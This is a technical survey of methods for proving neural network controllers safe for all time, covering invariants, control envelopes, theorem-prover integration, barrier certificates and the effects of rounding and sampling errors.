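1. Take the whole invariant as the first piece.
2. Use the network verifier to bound the controller's outputs over the piece.
3. Ask Z3 whether every state in the piece stays inside Inv for every output within those bounds. If so, the piece and its bounds become part of the bridge.
4. If not, ask whether every such step leaves Inv. If it does, the candidate is not inductive, and the algorithm stops.
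5. Otherwise cut the piece in half along every variable and repeat. The bounds are usually tighter on smaller pieces.

The test problem is a point moving through a two-dimensional maze. The network reads the position (x, y) and outputs a movement (a, b), which takes the point to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The safe region runs from 0.22 to 0.98 in x and from 0.54 to 0.98 in y. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller box, from 0.25 to 0.95 in x and from 0.55 to 0.95 in y. In a second version, an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement.

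| Hidden neurons | Exact movement: undivided | Divided | Uncertain movement: undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 40 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 0.5 s | 3,002 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | over 1 hour | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 128 | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (not inductive) | over 1 hour | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | over 1 hour | 5.2 s |

The same candidate worked for 17 of the 18 networks. For the other network, the algorithm found a piece from which every state leaves the box. That rules out this candidate, but the loop may still be safe, because a different set might be invariant.

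Network width made little difference. With exact movement, the smallest network needed 12 rounds of cutting and the largest 38. The number of state variables would matter more, because halving a piece along every variable gives four pieces in two dimensions but 4,096 in twelve, the dimension of the competition's airplane and quadrotor. The maze is also a favourable case because a single box is invariant, whereas for the two cars somebody would have to supply the whole staircase of boxes.

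Zhou and Tripakis leave generating candidate invariants automatically to future work. A language model could perhaps propose them, as one does for ESBMC, since a wrong guess on a problem like the maze would take only a few seconds to check.

### Proving the rules before checking the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from what control engineers already know about safe behaviour. Its method, VerSAILLE, needs a control envelope, a set of rules for which actions a controller may take in each state. For the two cars, an envelope could allow braking in every state but allow accelerating only when the gap leaves enough room to brake afterwards.

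A person first proves that every controller obeying the envelope is safe for all time. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it. Because the logic covers continuous motion, the proof also applies between the controller's decisions. The proof relies on an inductive invariant, which can come from the control literature.

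A tool called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action. A solver checks whether the invariant contains a state in which the network's action violates the formula. If it proves that there is no such state, the loop with the network is safe for all time. Teuber and colleagues prove the environment's half only once, so a retrained controller needs only a new network query, whereas Zhou and Tripakis check that half again for every network.

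The formula usually contains nonlinear terms, such as the square of the closing speed in a braking distance, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore bound each nonlinear term above and below with linear pieces and pass the resulting problem to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, their tool examines the region of inputs that activate the same neurons as the counterexample. The network is linear on that region, so an exact solver can test the original nonlinear condition with only the network's inputs as unknowns. For cruise control, the analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and the approximation used.

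Teuber and colleagues mainly tested networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. The envelope and the invariant came from an earlier published proof. They checked eight networks for an intruder in level flight. Two passed, each in about 20 minutes. These are the networks used after the pilot has been advised not to climb or not to descend. One of the two proofs needed the exact check because the linear approximation had produced false counterexamples.

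The other six networks failed. For each, the tool listed every region where the advice breaks the rules, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one example, the network tells the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two successful proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" advice, and a partial analysis of climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

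In another case, a network steering a zeppelin through wind gusts performed very well in tests. But verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because it was vulnerable to unlikely gusts that random testing had missed.

A network that fails such a check may still be safe, because the envelope may forbid a harmless action or the counterexample may start from a state that no run reaches. Still, Teuber and colleagues say that the bottleneck for further case studies is a shortage of neural control systems that are safe for all time. The same problem arose in the docking study, whose original controller did not have the desired property.

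### Joining the two proofs in a theorem prover

VerSAILLE produces one result in KeYmaera X and another in a network verifier. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still had to join the two results on paper, and no program checked that both were about the same property. With the paper's tool, Vehicle, the user writes the network's property once, and the tool translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement that a theorem prover can use. Vehicle now supports Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

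The running example is a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. Let p be the car's sideways position, v its sideways velocity, w the wind and s the sensor reading. One step is

w′ = w + shift,  p′ = p + v + w′,  v′ = v + f(s′, s)

where the network f sees only the new reading and the previous one. The network has to satisfy a single condition. Whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

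|f(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

This is enough to keep the car within 3 units of the centre line forever. One suitable invariant is the set of all states with |p| < 3, |s − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2. It includes the state in which the car is at rest on the centre line, the air is still and the reading is accurate. The next position is p + v + w plus the change in the wind, so it is less than 3 units from the centre line.

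It remains to show that the sum p + v + w stays below 2 in size. Since v + w′ equals p′ − p, the new sum is

p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + f(s′, s)

By the network's condition, f(s′, s) is within 1.25 of s − 2s′. The new sum is therefore within 1.25 of 2(p′ − s′) − (p − s), which contains only sensor errors and is at most 0.75 in absolute value. So the new sum is again below 2, and no step leaves the invariant.

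The wind may grow stronger forever in this model, as long as the car's velocity cancels it. Like the positions of the two cars, w and v are individually unbounded, and only a combination of variables stays bounded. An octagon could not express this bound because it involves three variables. Daggitt and colleagues proved safety for all time in each of the four theorem provers.

### The vancomycin controller

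Sirman and colleagues used Vehicle and Rocq for Vancomycert, their system for dosing vancomycin. Its neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

In the model, a dose D raises the concentration to a peak, after which the drug's contribution declines. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition on the network is linear:

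c + K·D ≤ L

Here c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose, L is the toxic limit and K depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. Marabou must prove the condition for every c between 0 and L and every patient in the allowed ranges. In a specification given by Daggitt and colleagues, L is 30 and K works out to about 0.0415, so the network may give at most about 480 units at a concentration of 10.

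The proof for all time is an induction over the doses. The doses must be far enough apart for each one to peak before the next, so all the earlier contributions are declining when the network chooses a new dose, and the new one adds at most K·D. The concentration stays below L until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long because it also has to handle derivatives and exponentials. It treats the patient's constants as parameters, so it doesn't have to be redone for each patient, but Marabou must check the network again with the new values.

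The formal theorem is slightly narrower than this description because it adds up only the drug that the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from later totals. The same argument should cover that drug too, provided it is already declining. Marabou also cannot handle strict inequalities, so when the concentration is within 1% of the limit L, Sirman and colleagues require a dose below a tiny threshold and count it as zero.

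A network that never gives a dose would satisfy the safety condition, just as a cruise controller that always brakes would. Sirman and colleagues trained their network only to show that a network can meet the specification, so they have not evaluated how well it treats patients.

Rocq takes Marabou's result as an assumption without rechecking it, so an error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the conclusion. Both teams want to address this with verifiers that output proofs the theorem prover could check.

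### Computing an invariant set for a finished controller

In all the work described so far that came after Bacci and colleagues, people had to find the invariant. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) try to compute one for a controller they cannot change, such as one a manufacturer submits for certification. They use α,β-CROWN, a network verifier that can now treat the controller and the equations of motion as one function, so it can check directly whether a box of states maps into itself in one step. Zhou and Tripakis could not do this with the verifiers they tried.

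Many loops, however, have no invariant box. The damped rotation turns the state by about 53 degrees and shrinks it by 1% at each step, which moves the corners of any upright box outside that box. Discs around the origin are invariant, so the check would succeed in coordinates that turn circles into squares.

Song and colleagues train a second, invertible network to find such coordinates. They fix a cube in the new coordinates and adjust the invertible network until simulated three-step trajectories stay inside it. Then α,β-CROWN checks whether every state in the cube remains there after one step. If the check succeeds, mapping the cube back to the original coordinates gives an invariant set. Poor training can make the check fail but cannot produce a false proof.

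The method found a set for each of the 45 controllers in the experiments. Twenty controlled a pendulum (two state variables), 20 controlled a cart-pole (four), and five controlled a vertical-takeoff aircraft (six). The pendulum and cart-pole controllers had 128 neurons, and the aircraft controllers had 24.

The aircraft sets had only 0.016% to 0.025% of the volume that experts had requested, but along five of the six axes they were on average at least half as long as requested. They must therefore be thin and slanted, with variables that depend closely on each other, and a start slightly outside the set has no guarantee. To prove safety, an invariant set must also contain the initial states and exclude the bad ones, but the training only steers it towards a preferred centre and scale.

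In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) use a neural network to model the system being controlled rather than the controller. They look for all the states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system within its limits forever. From any other state, the system will eventually leave those limits under every controller. The algorithm divides the states into boxes and classifies each box as proven inside this set, proven outside it, or undecided. Smaller boxes leave less of the state space undecided.

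Ye and colleagues give two examples, each with two state variables. For keeping a car in its lane, the computation took less than four seconds at every resolution. For steering through a turbulent flow, doubling the resolution from 2,048 to 4,096 cells per side raised the time from 4 to 34 minutes. For each certified box, they also obtain inputs that keep the system inside the certified set. These inputs amount to a control envelope. The envelope does not prove any particular controller safe, but a verifier could check a trained controller against it.

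### What people supply and what the solver checks

| Work | People supply | The solver checks | Largest controller, hidden neurons | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and colleagues | directions of the template | how far each set extends after one step | 2 × 64 | 2 to 6 |
| Zhou and Tripakis | the invariant | output bounds on pieces of it, then the motion | 2 × 1,024 | 2 |
| Teuber and colleagues, aircraft | rules, invariant and proof | that the network obeys the rules in the invariant | 6 × 45 | 3 |
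| Daggitt and colleagues, wind | invariant and proof | one inequality on the output | – | 4 |
| Sirman and colleagues | invariant and proof | one inequality on the dose | 128, 64 | 5 network inputs |
| Song and colleagues | a preferred centre and scale | that a cube maps into itself | 128 in total | 2 to 6 |

Each of these queries contains only one copy of the controller. This largely explains why the networks can be bigger than those in the k-induction studies, which had at most 48 hidden neurons. The number of state variables limits these methods more than network size does. None of the systems has more than six state variables, and the largest network controls a system with only two.

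The methods that need the most human work also produce the most reusable results. The proofs about the wind and the drug hold for every network that meets the stated inequality, and the aircraft rules apply to any new version of the advisory networks. Bacci and colleagues must recompute the reachable sets for each controller, although one template worked for all 22 cruise controllers.

If engineers already know a rule for safe behaviour, such as a braking distance or a maximum dose, checking the network against that rule seems the better choice. This requires one proof by hand, and a failed check shows exactly where the network breaks the rule. Without such a rule, a tool has to find the invariant. Results from Bacci and colleagues and from Song and colleagues suggest that this is feasible for up to about six state variables, though someone may still have to choose the right template, and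 the invariant set may be too small to be useful.

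## Comparison: barrier certificates that borrow from k-induction and interpolation

A barrier certificate also proves safety for all time, but it is a function rather than a set. It assigns each state a number, and the states where that number is zero or less form the invariant. Control engineers have used such functions for about two decades. More recently, researchers have used ideas from k-induction and interpolation to relax the conditions these functions must meet.

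### A function in place of a set

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, state three conditions for a function B to be a barrier certificate:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- B(s) > 0 for every bad state s.
- If B(s) ≤ 0 and s can step to s′, then B(s′) ≤ 0.

These are the conditions for an inductive strengthening, applied to the set where B ≤ 0. A function can easily describe a curved set. For example, B = x² + y² − 1 is a barrier certificate for the undamped rotation, which no finite union of polyhedra can prove safe.

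Many methods replace the third condition with a stricter one, B(s′) ≤ B(s) for every state. This is easier to give to an optimiser because it contains no "if", but it can rule out every usable function. For example, the doubling loop x′ = x + max(0, x) starts in [−1, 0] and must keep x ≤ 1. The function B = x meets the original conditions. The stricter condition requires B(1.5) ≤ B(0.75) ≤ B(0.375) and so on as x approaches 0, so if B is continuous, B(0) is at least B(1.5). But B(1.5) must be positive because 1.5 is a bad state, and B(0) must be at most 0 because 0 is an initial state. So no continuous function, including any ReLU network, can serve as B under the stricter condition.

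### Letting the function rise for a few steps

In 2021, Anand and colleagues relaxed the stricter condition with an idea from k-induction. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, by Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, restates their definition. Write f(s) for the next state and fᵏ(s) for the state after k steps. For some k and some ε ≥ 0, the function must satisfy

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
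- B(s) > (k − 1)·ε for every bad state,
- B(f(s)) ≤ B(s) + ε for every state, and
- B(fᵏ(s)) ≤ B(s) for every state.

The function B may rise by up to ε at each step, provided that it is no higher after any k steps than before them. This implies safety for all time, because any number of steps can be written as q·k + r, with r less than k. The fourth condition, applied q times from the initial state, gives B ≤ 0 after q·k steps. The remaining r steps raise B by at most r·ε, which is at most (k − 1)·ε, and B is greater than (k − 1)·ε in every bad state.

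The proof uses the last two conditions only at states where B is low. For k = 2, Wooding and colleagues note that both conditions need to hold only where B ≤ 0.

A small loop with one ReLU neuron shows the benefit. Let x be a position, y a queued command, and

x′ = 2y  and  y′ = max(0, x)/4

The loop starts anywhere within distance 1 of the origin, and a state is bad if it is more than 2 from the origin. One candidate barrier is B = x² + y² − 1. The state (0, 1) steps to (2, 0), which raises B from 0 to 3, so B fails for k = 1. A larger or smaller circle does not help, because a step can double the distance from the origin of any point on the y-axis.

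For k = 2 and ε = 3, the same function satisfies the conditions. One step raises B by at most 3y², which is at most 3 where B ≤ 0. Two steps give x″ = max(0, x)/2 and y″ = max(0, y)/2, so the distance from the origin at least halves and B does not rise over the two steps. Bad states have B > 3, as required. An ordinary certificate also exists, x² + 4y² − 4, but finding it requires stretching the circle into the right ellipse.

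A k-inductive certificate B that meets its conditions at every state always yields an ordinary certificate. Let V(s) be the largest value of B at s and the next k − 1 states. When the loop takes a step, the only new value in this maximum is B(fᵏ(s)), which is no larger than B(s), so V never rises. V is at most (k − 1)·ε at initial states and greater than (k − 1)·ε at bad ones, so V − (k − 1)·ε is an ordinary certificate. Raising k therefore allows a simpler B, but it cannot prove safety for a loop that has no ordinary certificate. Writing out V takes k − 1 copies of the loop, including the controller.

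Other papers use the name "k-inductive" for a condition that applies k-induction more directly, to the set of states where B is at or below a certain level. If k states in a row are in this set, the next state must be too.

### Several functions in a row

The interpolation-inspired version replaces B with a sequence B₀, B₁, …, Bₘ. B₀ must be at most 0 on the initial states, and every Bᵢ must be positive on the bad states. If Bᵢ is at most 0 at one state, Bᵢ₊₁ must be at most 0 at the next, and once Bₘ is at most 0 it must stay so. The state after i steps therefore satisfies Bᵢ ≤ 0 for i ≤ m, and every later state satisfies Bₘ ≤ 0.

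This allows simpler functions because only the last one has to describe an invariant, and that invariant need not contain the initial states. Suppose x halves at every step, starts between 2 and 2.3, and must avoid the interval from 1.6 to 1.9. Every run jumps over the bad interval at the first step. A single linear function cannot prove this, because it would have to be low on both sides of the bad interval and high in between. Two linear functions can, if x never exceeds 3:

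B₀ = 1.95 − x  and  B₁ = x − 1.5

The pointwise minimum of the functions, min(B₀, B₁), is an ordinary certificate, so the advantage is again simplicity. The sequence resembles the growing union of sets in McMillan's algorithm, but it doesn't use a refutation or a Craig interpolant.

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) combines both relaxations for systems with random noise. It gives a lower bound on the probability that a run never reaches a bad state, however long it lasts. In the basic version, B is never negative, is at most γ on the initial states and at least 1 on the bad ones, and its expected value does not rise from one step to the next. The probability of never reaching a bad state is then at least 1 − γ. The relaxed versions subtract somewhat more than γ from 1, but they can still give better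 bounds because their conditions are easier to meet.

Their example is the halving loop with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.05:

| Polynomials | Degree | k | Proved probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.495 |

The bounds seem to be low because cubic polynomials fit this problem poorly. Oumer and colleagues instead attribute them to reachable states lying close to the bad ones, but landing in the bad interval on the first step would take noise of at least nine standard deviations, so the true probability of safety is probably very close to 1. The analysis also freezes any run that is about to leave the chosen state space, so it bounds the chance of reaching a bad state before leaving.

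The method did better on a four-variable population model. No single polynomial up to degree 8 worked, but three of degree 6 proved a probability of 0.9997 in 207 seconds. Adding k-induction with k = 2 reduced this to two polynomials of degree 5, though the search took 1,739 seconds. Lower degrees matter because, in four variables, going from degree 6 to degree 10 multiplies the number of unknowns by about 13. Each extra polynomial adds only a fixed number. None of these systems contains a neural controller.

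The 2026 paper extends the sequence idea to closure certificates, which are functions T(x, y) of two states. T must be at least 0 whenever a run can get from x to y, and negative whenever x is initial and y is bad. In the interpolation-inspired version, T₀ covers pairs one step apart, T₁ covers pairs two steps apart, and so on until the last function covers all longer distances. Unlike ordinary barrier certificates, closure certificates can also prove that a run visits some region only finitely often, by requiring a value to drop by a fixed amount between visits. However, they double the number of variables, which would be a serious problem for a method that already works poorly with more than a few.

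### Existence without a method

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour state that a system is safe exactly when a k-inductive barrier function exists, using the version based on k consecutive states. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states the same for ordinary certificates.

The theorem gives no way to find a certificate or to check one, because it allows B to be any function, even a discontinuous or uncomputable one. If a system is safe, let B be 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. This function meets all the conditions for every k, for the same reason that the reachable set is an inductive strengthening, but writing it down requires already knowing which states are reachable.

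Any practical restriction on B can break the equivalence. The inputs on which a ReLU network outputs 0 or less form a finite union of polyhedra, so no ReLU network of any size is a barrier certificate for the undamped rotation. K-inductive ReLU certificates fail too, because the ordinary invariants they imply would also be finite unions of polyhedra. No algorithm can decide safety for every ReLU loop, so no search for certificates that a solver can check will succeed on every safe loop.

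### Training a network as the certificate

If nobody knows a suitable formula for B, a common approach is to train a neural network as the candidate. The training loss adds up how far the network violates each condition at a set of sampled states. A solver then searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, training resumes with that state and some of its neighbours added to the training set. The loop ends when the solver proves there is no violation or the user stops it.

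Wooding and colleagues trained k-inductive certificates this way. Their hardest example has two state variables and a certificate with four hidden neurons. The first candidate failed, so they added 20 points near the counterexample and retrained. The solver dReal accepted the second candidate for k = 2 and ε = 0.1. This second candidate failed the ordinary conditions, with a counterexample near (0.639, −2). In their experiments, k-inductive certificates generally needed fewer rounds of training than ordinary ones.

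"Neural" refers only to the certificate here, because none of the loops has a neural controller. Wooding and colleagues also treat the equations of motion as unknown and reconstruct them from one short run. This requires noise-free data and a list of candidate terms that includes every term in the true equations, so only the coefficients are really unknown.

The proof for this example also does not cover all time. The solver checked states in the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2, assuming that no step leaves it. But under the published equations, a run that starts at (1, −1.5) leaves the square within 80 steps, because its second variable rises by at least 0.04 at every step. The certificate shows only that such a run avoids the bad region until it leaves the square.

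Checking a candidate certificate is often harder than training it. Oumer and colleagues cite a case in which computing certificates took about two minutes, but Z3 ran for up to the six-hour time limit on verifying them. When the loop contains a neural controller, even the ordinary one-step condition involves the controller and two copies of the certificate, one for the current state and one for the next.

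*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact solvers with linear bounds on the certificate, its gradient and the equations of motion. The gradient is needed because the method works in continuous time. Where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the certificate is valid, the method splits the state space into smaller regions. It verified larger certificates than SMT-based methods could. These certificates show that some safe input exists in each state, so a particular controller would still need its own check.

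### Certificates for trained controllers

Two studies from 2024 do put a neural controller in the loop. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained certificates for controllers of a pendulum, a cart-pole, a cart with a rotating arm and a small benchmark called B1, all with random errors in the sensor readings. They found no ordinary certificate for the cart-pole with errors up to 0.01 or for the rotating arm with errors up to 0.02, but they did find 2-inductive ones, which cover every sequence of sensor errors within those limits.

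Their definition is the one based on k states in a row. To avoid its "if", they require

B(sₖ) ≤ τ₀·B(s₀) + … + τₖ₋₁·B(sₖ₋₁)

for some non-negative numbers τ. If every value on the right is at most 0, the new value must be too. These results are the closest that published work seems to have come to a k-induction proof of safety for a trained continuous-state controller. They depend on a trained certificate to supply the stronger property, and on the assumption that the loop stays in a bounded state space.

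With larger sensor errors, Zhi and colleagues could only bound the probability of safety. For this task, 2-inductive certificates took 25% less time on average to train and check than ordinary ones, but gave looser bounds. To check the probabilistic conditions, they tested a grid of states and added a margin large enough to cover the gaps between grid points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

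The second study is the docking spacecraft, where a certificate covers both arrival and the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate, V, together, checked the conditions with Marabou, and retrained on any counterexamples. For some constants α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0, the conditions are:

- V ≥ γ everywhere.
- V ≤ β on the initial states.
- V ≥ α on the bad states.
- Outside the docking region, V falls by at least ε at every step from a state where V ≤ β.

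A run starts with V ≤ β, and V falls at every step until docking, so the run cannot reach a bad state before then. V also cannot fall below γ, so the spacecraft docks within (β − γ)/ε steps. The k-induction result did not show that the spacecraft ever docks. The conditions don't restrict what happens after docking, but the task ends there.

The speed limit compares two straight-line lengths, which Marabou cannot handle exactly. Mandal and colleagues therefore approximate each length using 400 directions, with an error of at most about 0.003%, and round so that the bad set can only grow. They call the certificate results the most complete they had obtained for this problem and describe them in full in a companion paper.

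### Thousands of state variables

Alavi and colleagues report certificates for systems with up to 13,659 state variables, compared with four in the docking study. Their method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The set of bad states must also be closed upwards, meaning that raising a variable in a bad state leaves the state bad. Traffic density on a motorway is an example, if a state counts as bad whenever any section is too crowded.

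For these systems, a monotone certificate exists whenever the system is safe. One such certificate is 0 on every state at or below some reachable state and 1 elsewhere. This function is monotone, and no step leaves the set where it is 0, because lower states have lower successors. That set contains no bad state, because any reachable state above a bad one would itself be bad.

Monotonicity also greatly reduces the computation needed to check a certificate. The method divides the state space into boxes and simulates each box only from its lowest and highest corners. The check requires that if B is low along the run from the lowest corner, it is also low at the end of the run from the highest corner. These two runs cover every state in between, so the method doesn't have to simulate every corner of a box, which in 1,000 dimensions would mean 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners.

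The traffic model has 1,000 sections, with an uncertain inflow and no controller. Alavi and colleagues certified it in 542 seconds with k = 50,000. Such a large k would be impractical in a solver query, but here it only makes the simulations longer. For a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators, they trained a neural controller together with the certificate in 396 seconds with k = 2. The 13,659-state case took 787 seconds and uses the same kind of oscillators, connected like a power grid. It probably also includes a trained controller, since it has the same inputs and its number of samples follows the same pattern.

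We can infer little about neural controllers in general from these figures, because the results depend mostly on monotonicity. If the initial states form a box, the run from its highest corner under the largest disturbances stays above all others, so the traffic model is safe exactly when that single run is. For systems with a controller, always choosing the smallest input is at least as safe as any other policy, so safety alone doesn't require a neural network.

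The two-car system is not monotone under a useful controller. With the closing speed and the negative of the gap as state variables, the bad set is closed upwards, but the controller can reverse the order of two states. If they lie on either side of the line where the controller switches from accelerating to braking, the state with the slightly higher closing speed brakes and ends up with the lower one. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but such embeddings typically track an upper and a lower bound for each variable, which could bring back the growing boxes that limit reachable-set tools.

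## From the model to the running controller: rounding, sampling and modelling error

The proofs described so far are about a mathematical model, usually exact equations of motion and a network that computes with real numbers. The running controller rounds its arithmetic, acts only at certain moments and drives a system that the equations describe imperfectly. The guarantee applies to the running controller only if no step leaves the invariant once the model includes these differences.

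### What rounding does to an invariant

In 64-bit arithmetic, a single operation is typically wrong by at most about one part in 10¹⁶. For the undamped rotation, the disc of radius 1 is an invariant with no margin, because a state on its edge stays exactly on the edge. If rounding pushes the state outward by one part in 10¹⁶ at every step, a state on the edge leaves the disc at the first step and the proof no longer applies. The state still takes about 10¹⁴ steps to reach the safety limit of 1.01, which is more than 300,000 years at ten steps per second.

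Mainstream machine-learning libraries typically default to 32-bit numbers, as Manino and colleagues note. The relative error is then about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the state could reach the limit after 167,000 steps, or 4.6 hours. Real rounding errors partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the case where they don't.

Errors can do much more harm in the doubling loop, whose invariant, x ≤ 0, also has no margin. If a single error turns a position of 0 into 10⁻¹⁶, the loop keeps doubling it, and the position passes the safety limit of 1 after 54 steps.

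A contracting loop can stay within a fixed bound forever despite a small error at every step. In the loop x′ = 0.5x + e, with |e| ≤ d, if |x| ≤ r then |x′| ≤ 0.5r + d. This is at most r whenever r ≥ 2d, so x stays within any such bound at every later step. The damped rotation shrinks distances by only 1% per step, so the condition becomes 0.99r + d ≤ r, or r ≥ 100d. A state in the disc of radius 1 therefore stays there despite an error of up to 0.01 at every step, which is more than 100,000 times the 32-bit rounding error.

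### Rounding errors in verified networks

Researchers have found verified networks that misbehave because of rounding, though most are image classifiers and most cases were found by searching for them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just certify it. They then made tiny random changes to a nearby image until the network misclassified it, although the verifier had ruled that out. They had to find different images for different implementations of the same network.

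A certifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network itself runs in rounded arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested such a certifier and found false certificates for networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. For normally trained networks, they occurred only for input changes of about 10⁻⁶ or less. The search found none for input changes of the usual size.

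Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This barely changes the network in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those approvals.

The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the computer adds the 1 first and 1 if it adds the 1 last. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to hide behaviour that appears only on certain hardware or software, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

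Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input. A certificate that depends on monotonicity would have to allow for such dips.

These results may understate the problem for controllers. An image rarely lies within a rounding error of a classifier's decision boundary, but a cruise controller that alternates between braking and accelerating keeps returning to its switching line. The invariant has to hold for both actions close to that line.

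### Proofs for all time that allow for errors

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE to bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. Its simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall. The robot chooses a speed v towards the wall at least once every T seconds, and the control envelope allows any v ≥ 0 with p − T·v ≥ 0.

This envelope is safe in exact arithmetic, but no controller can follow it safely if speeds may be slightly wrong. At the wall the only permitted speed is 0, so any positive error causes a crash. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the robot can still creep forward a little in every period and can never move back, so the remedy is to let it reverse.

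Teuber and colleagues describe this as a game in which the controller picks an action and an opponent then picks the errors. An envelope is robust if the controller can always keep the system safe. They check robustness before they check the network, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a failed network proof was due to the network or the envelope. The network check then has to cover every combination of a state in the invariant and an error within the bounds.

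An earlier cruise-control envelope failed this test because it assumed that the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate. The braking-distance invariant for the two cars has the same weakness. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a state at the edge of the invariant has only 5 millimetres to spare after one step of braking at 1 m/s². Brakes that are 0.7% weaker than modelled use up that margin and take the state outside. An invariant designed for brakes as weak as 0.9 m/s² is

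d > 0, and if w > 0 then also d > w²/1.8 + w/10

At 8 m/s this requires a gap of 36.4 metres instead of 32.8, so it still contains the initial states, which have gaps of at least 40 metres. It holds for any braking rate between 0.9 and 1 m/s².

Teuber and colleagues repaired their envelope in a similar way and proved a cruise controller with 256 neurons safe for all time, even with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. The network check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when it assumed no errors. For the two aircraft networks that had passed the earlier check, the time rose from 19 to 27 minutes for one and from 16 to 19 minutes for the other.

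They then generated code in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, with a proven limit on the total rounding error. For the robot, a 32-bit version was wrong by at most 0.000005. The safety proof holds for errors up to 0.25, so a version with at most 17 bits was enough, and it ran in less than half the time. However, the 0.25 has to cover actuator error as well as rounding, so code that uses all of it leaves no margin for imprecise motors or brakes.

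### Between the steps

A discrete-time proof covers only the model's time steps. In the earlier barrier-certificate example, where x halves at every step, the loop is safe only because every run jumps over the bad interval. But if x is the position of a physical object, the object has to pass through that interval between steps, so every run is unsafe.

The model may also be slightly wrong at the steps themselves. The two-car equations compute the next gap from the closing speed at the start of the step, as if that speed stayed constant for a tenth of a second. This is Euler's method, which *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) also uses to turn a pendulum's motion into a transition system. If the car behind accelerates at 1 m/s², the true gap after one step is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 metres smaller than the model predicts.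 At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the network therefore has to brake at gaps up to 2.62 metres, rather than the 2.615 metres calculated from the model.

The same calculation gives a general margin. If the controller samples every T seconds and the second derivative of some safety measure is at most M in size, the measure can fall below a straight-line forecast by at most M·T²/2 between samples. Sampling twice as often cuts this margin to a quarter.

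*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that discrete-time barrier functions enforce safety only at the sampling times. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a second-order expansion to cover the time between samples, when the controller holds its output constant. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) adds a second-order margin to the condition the controller must meet at each sample.

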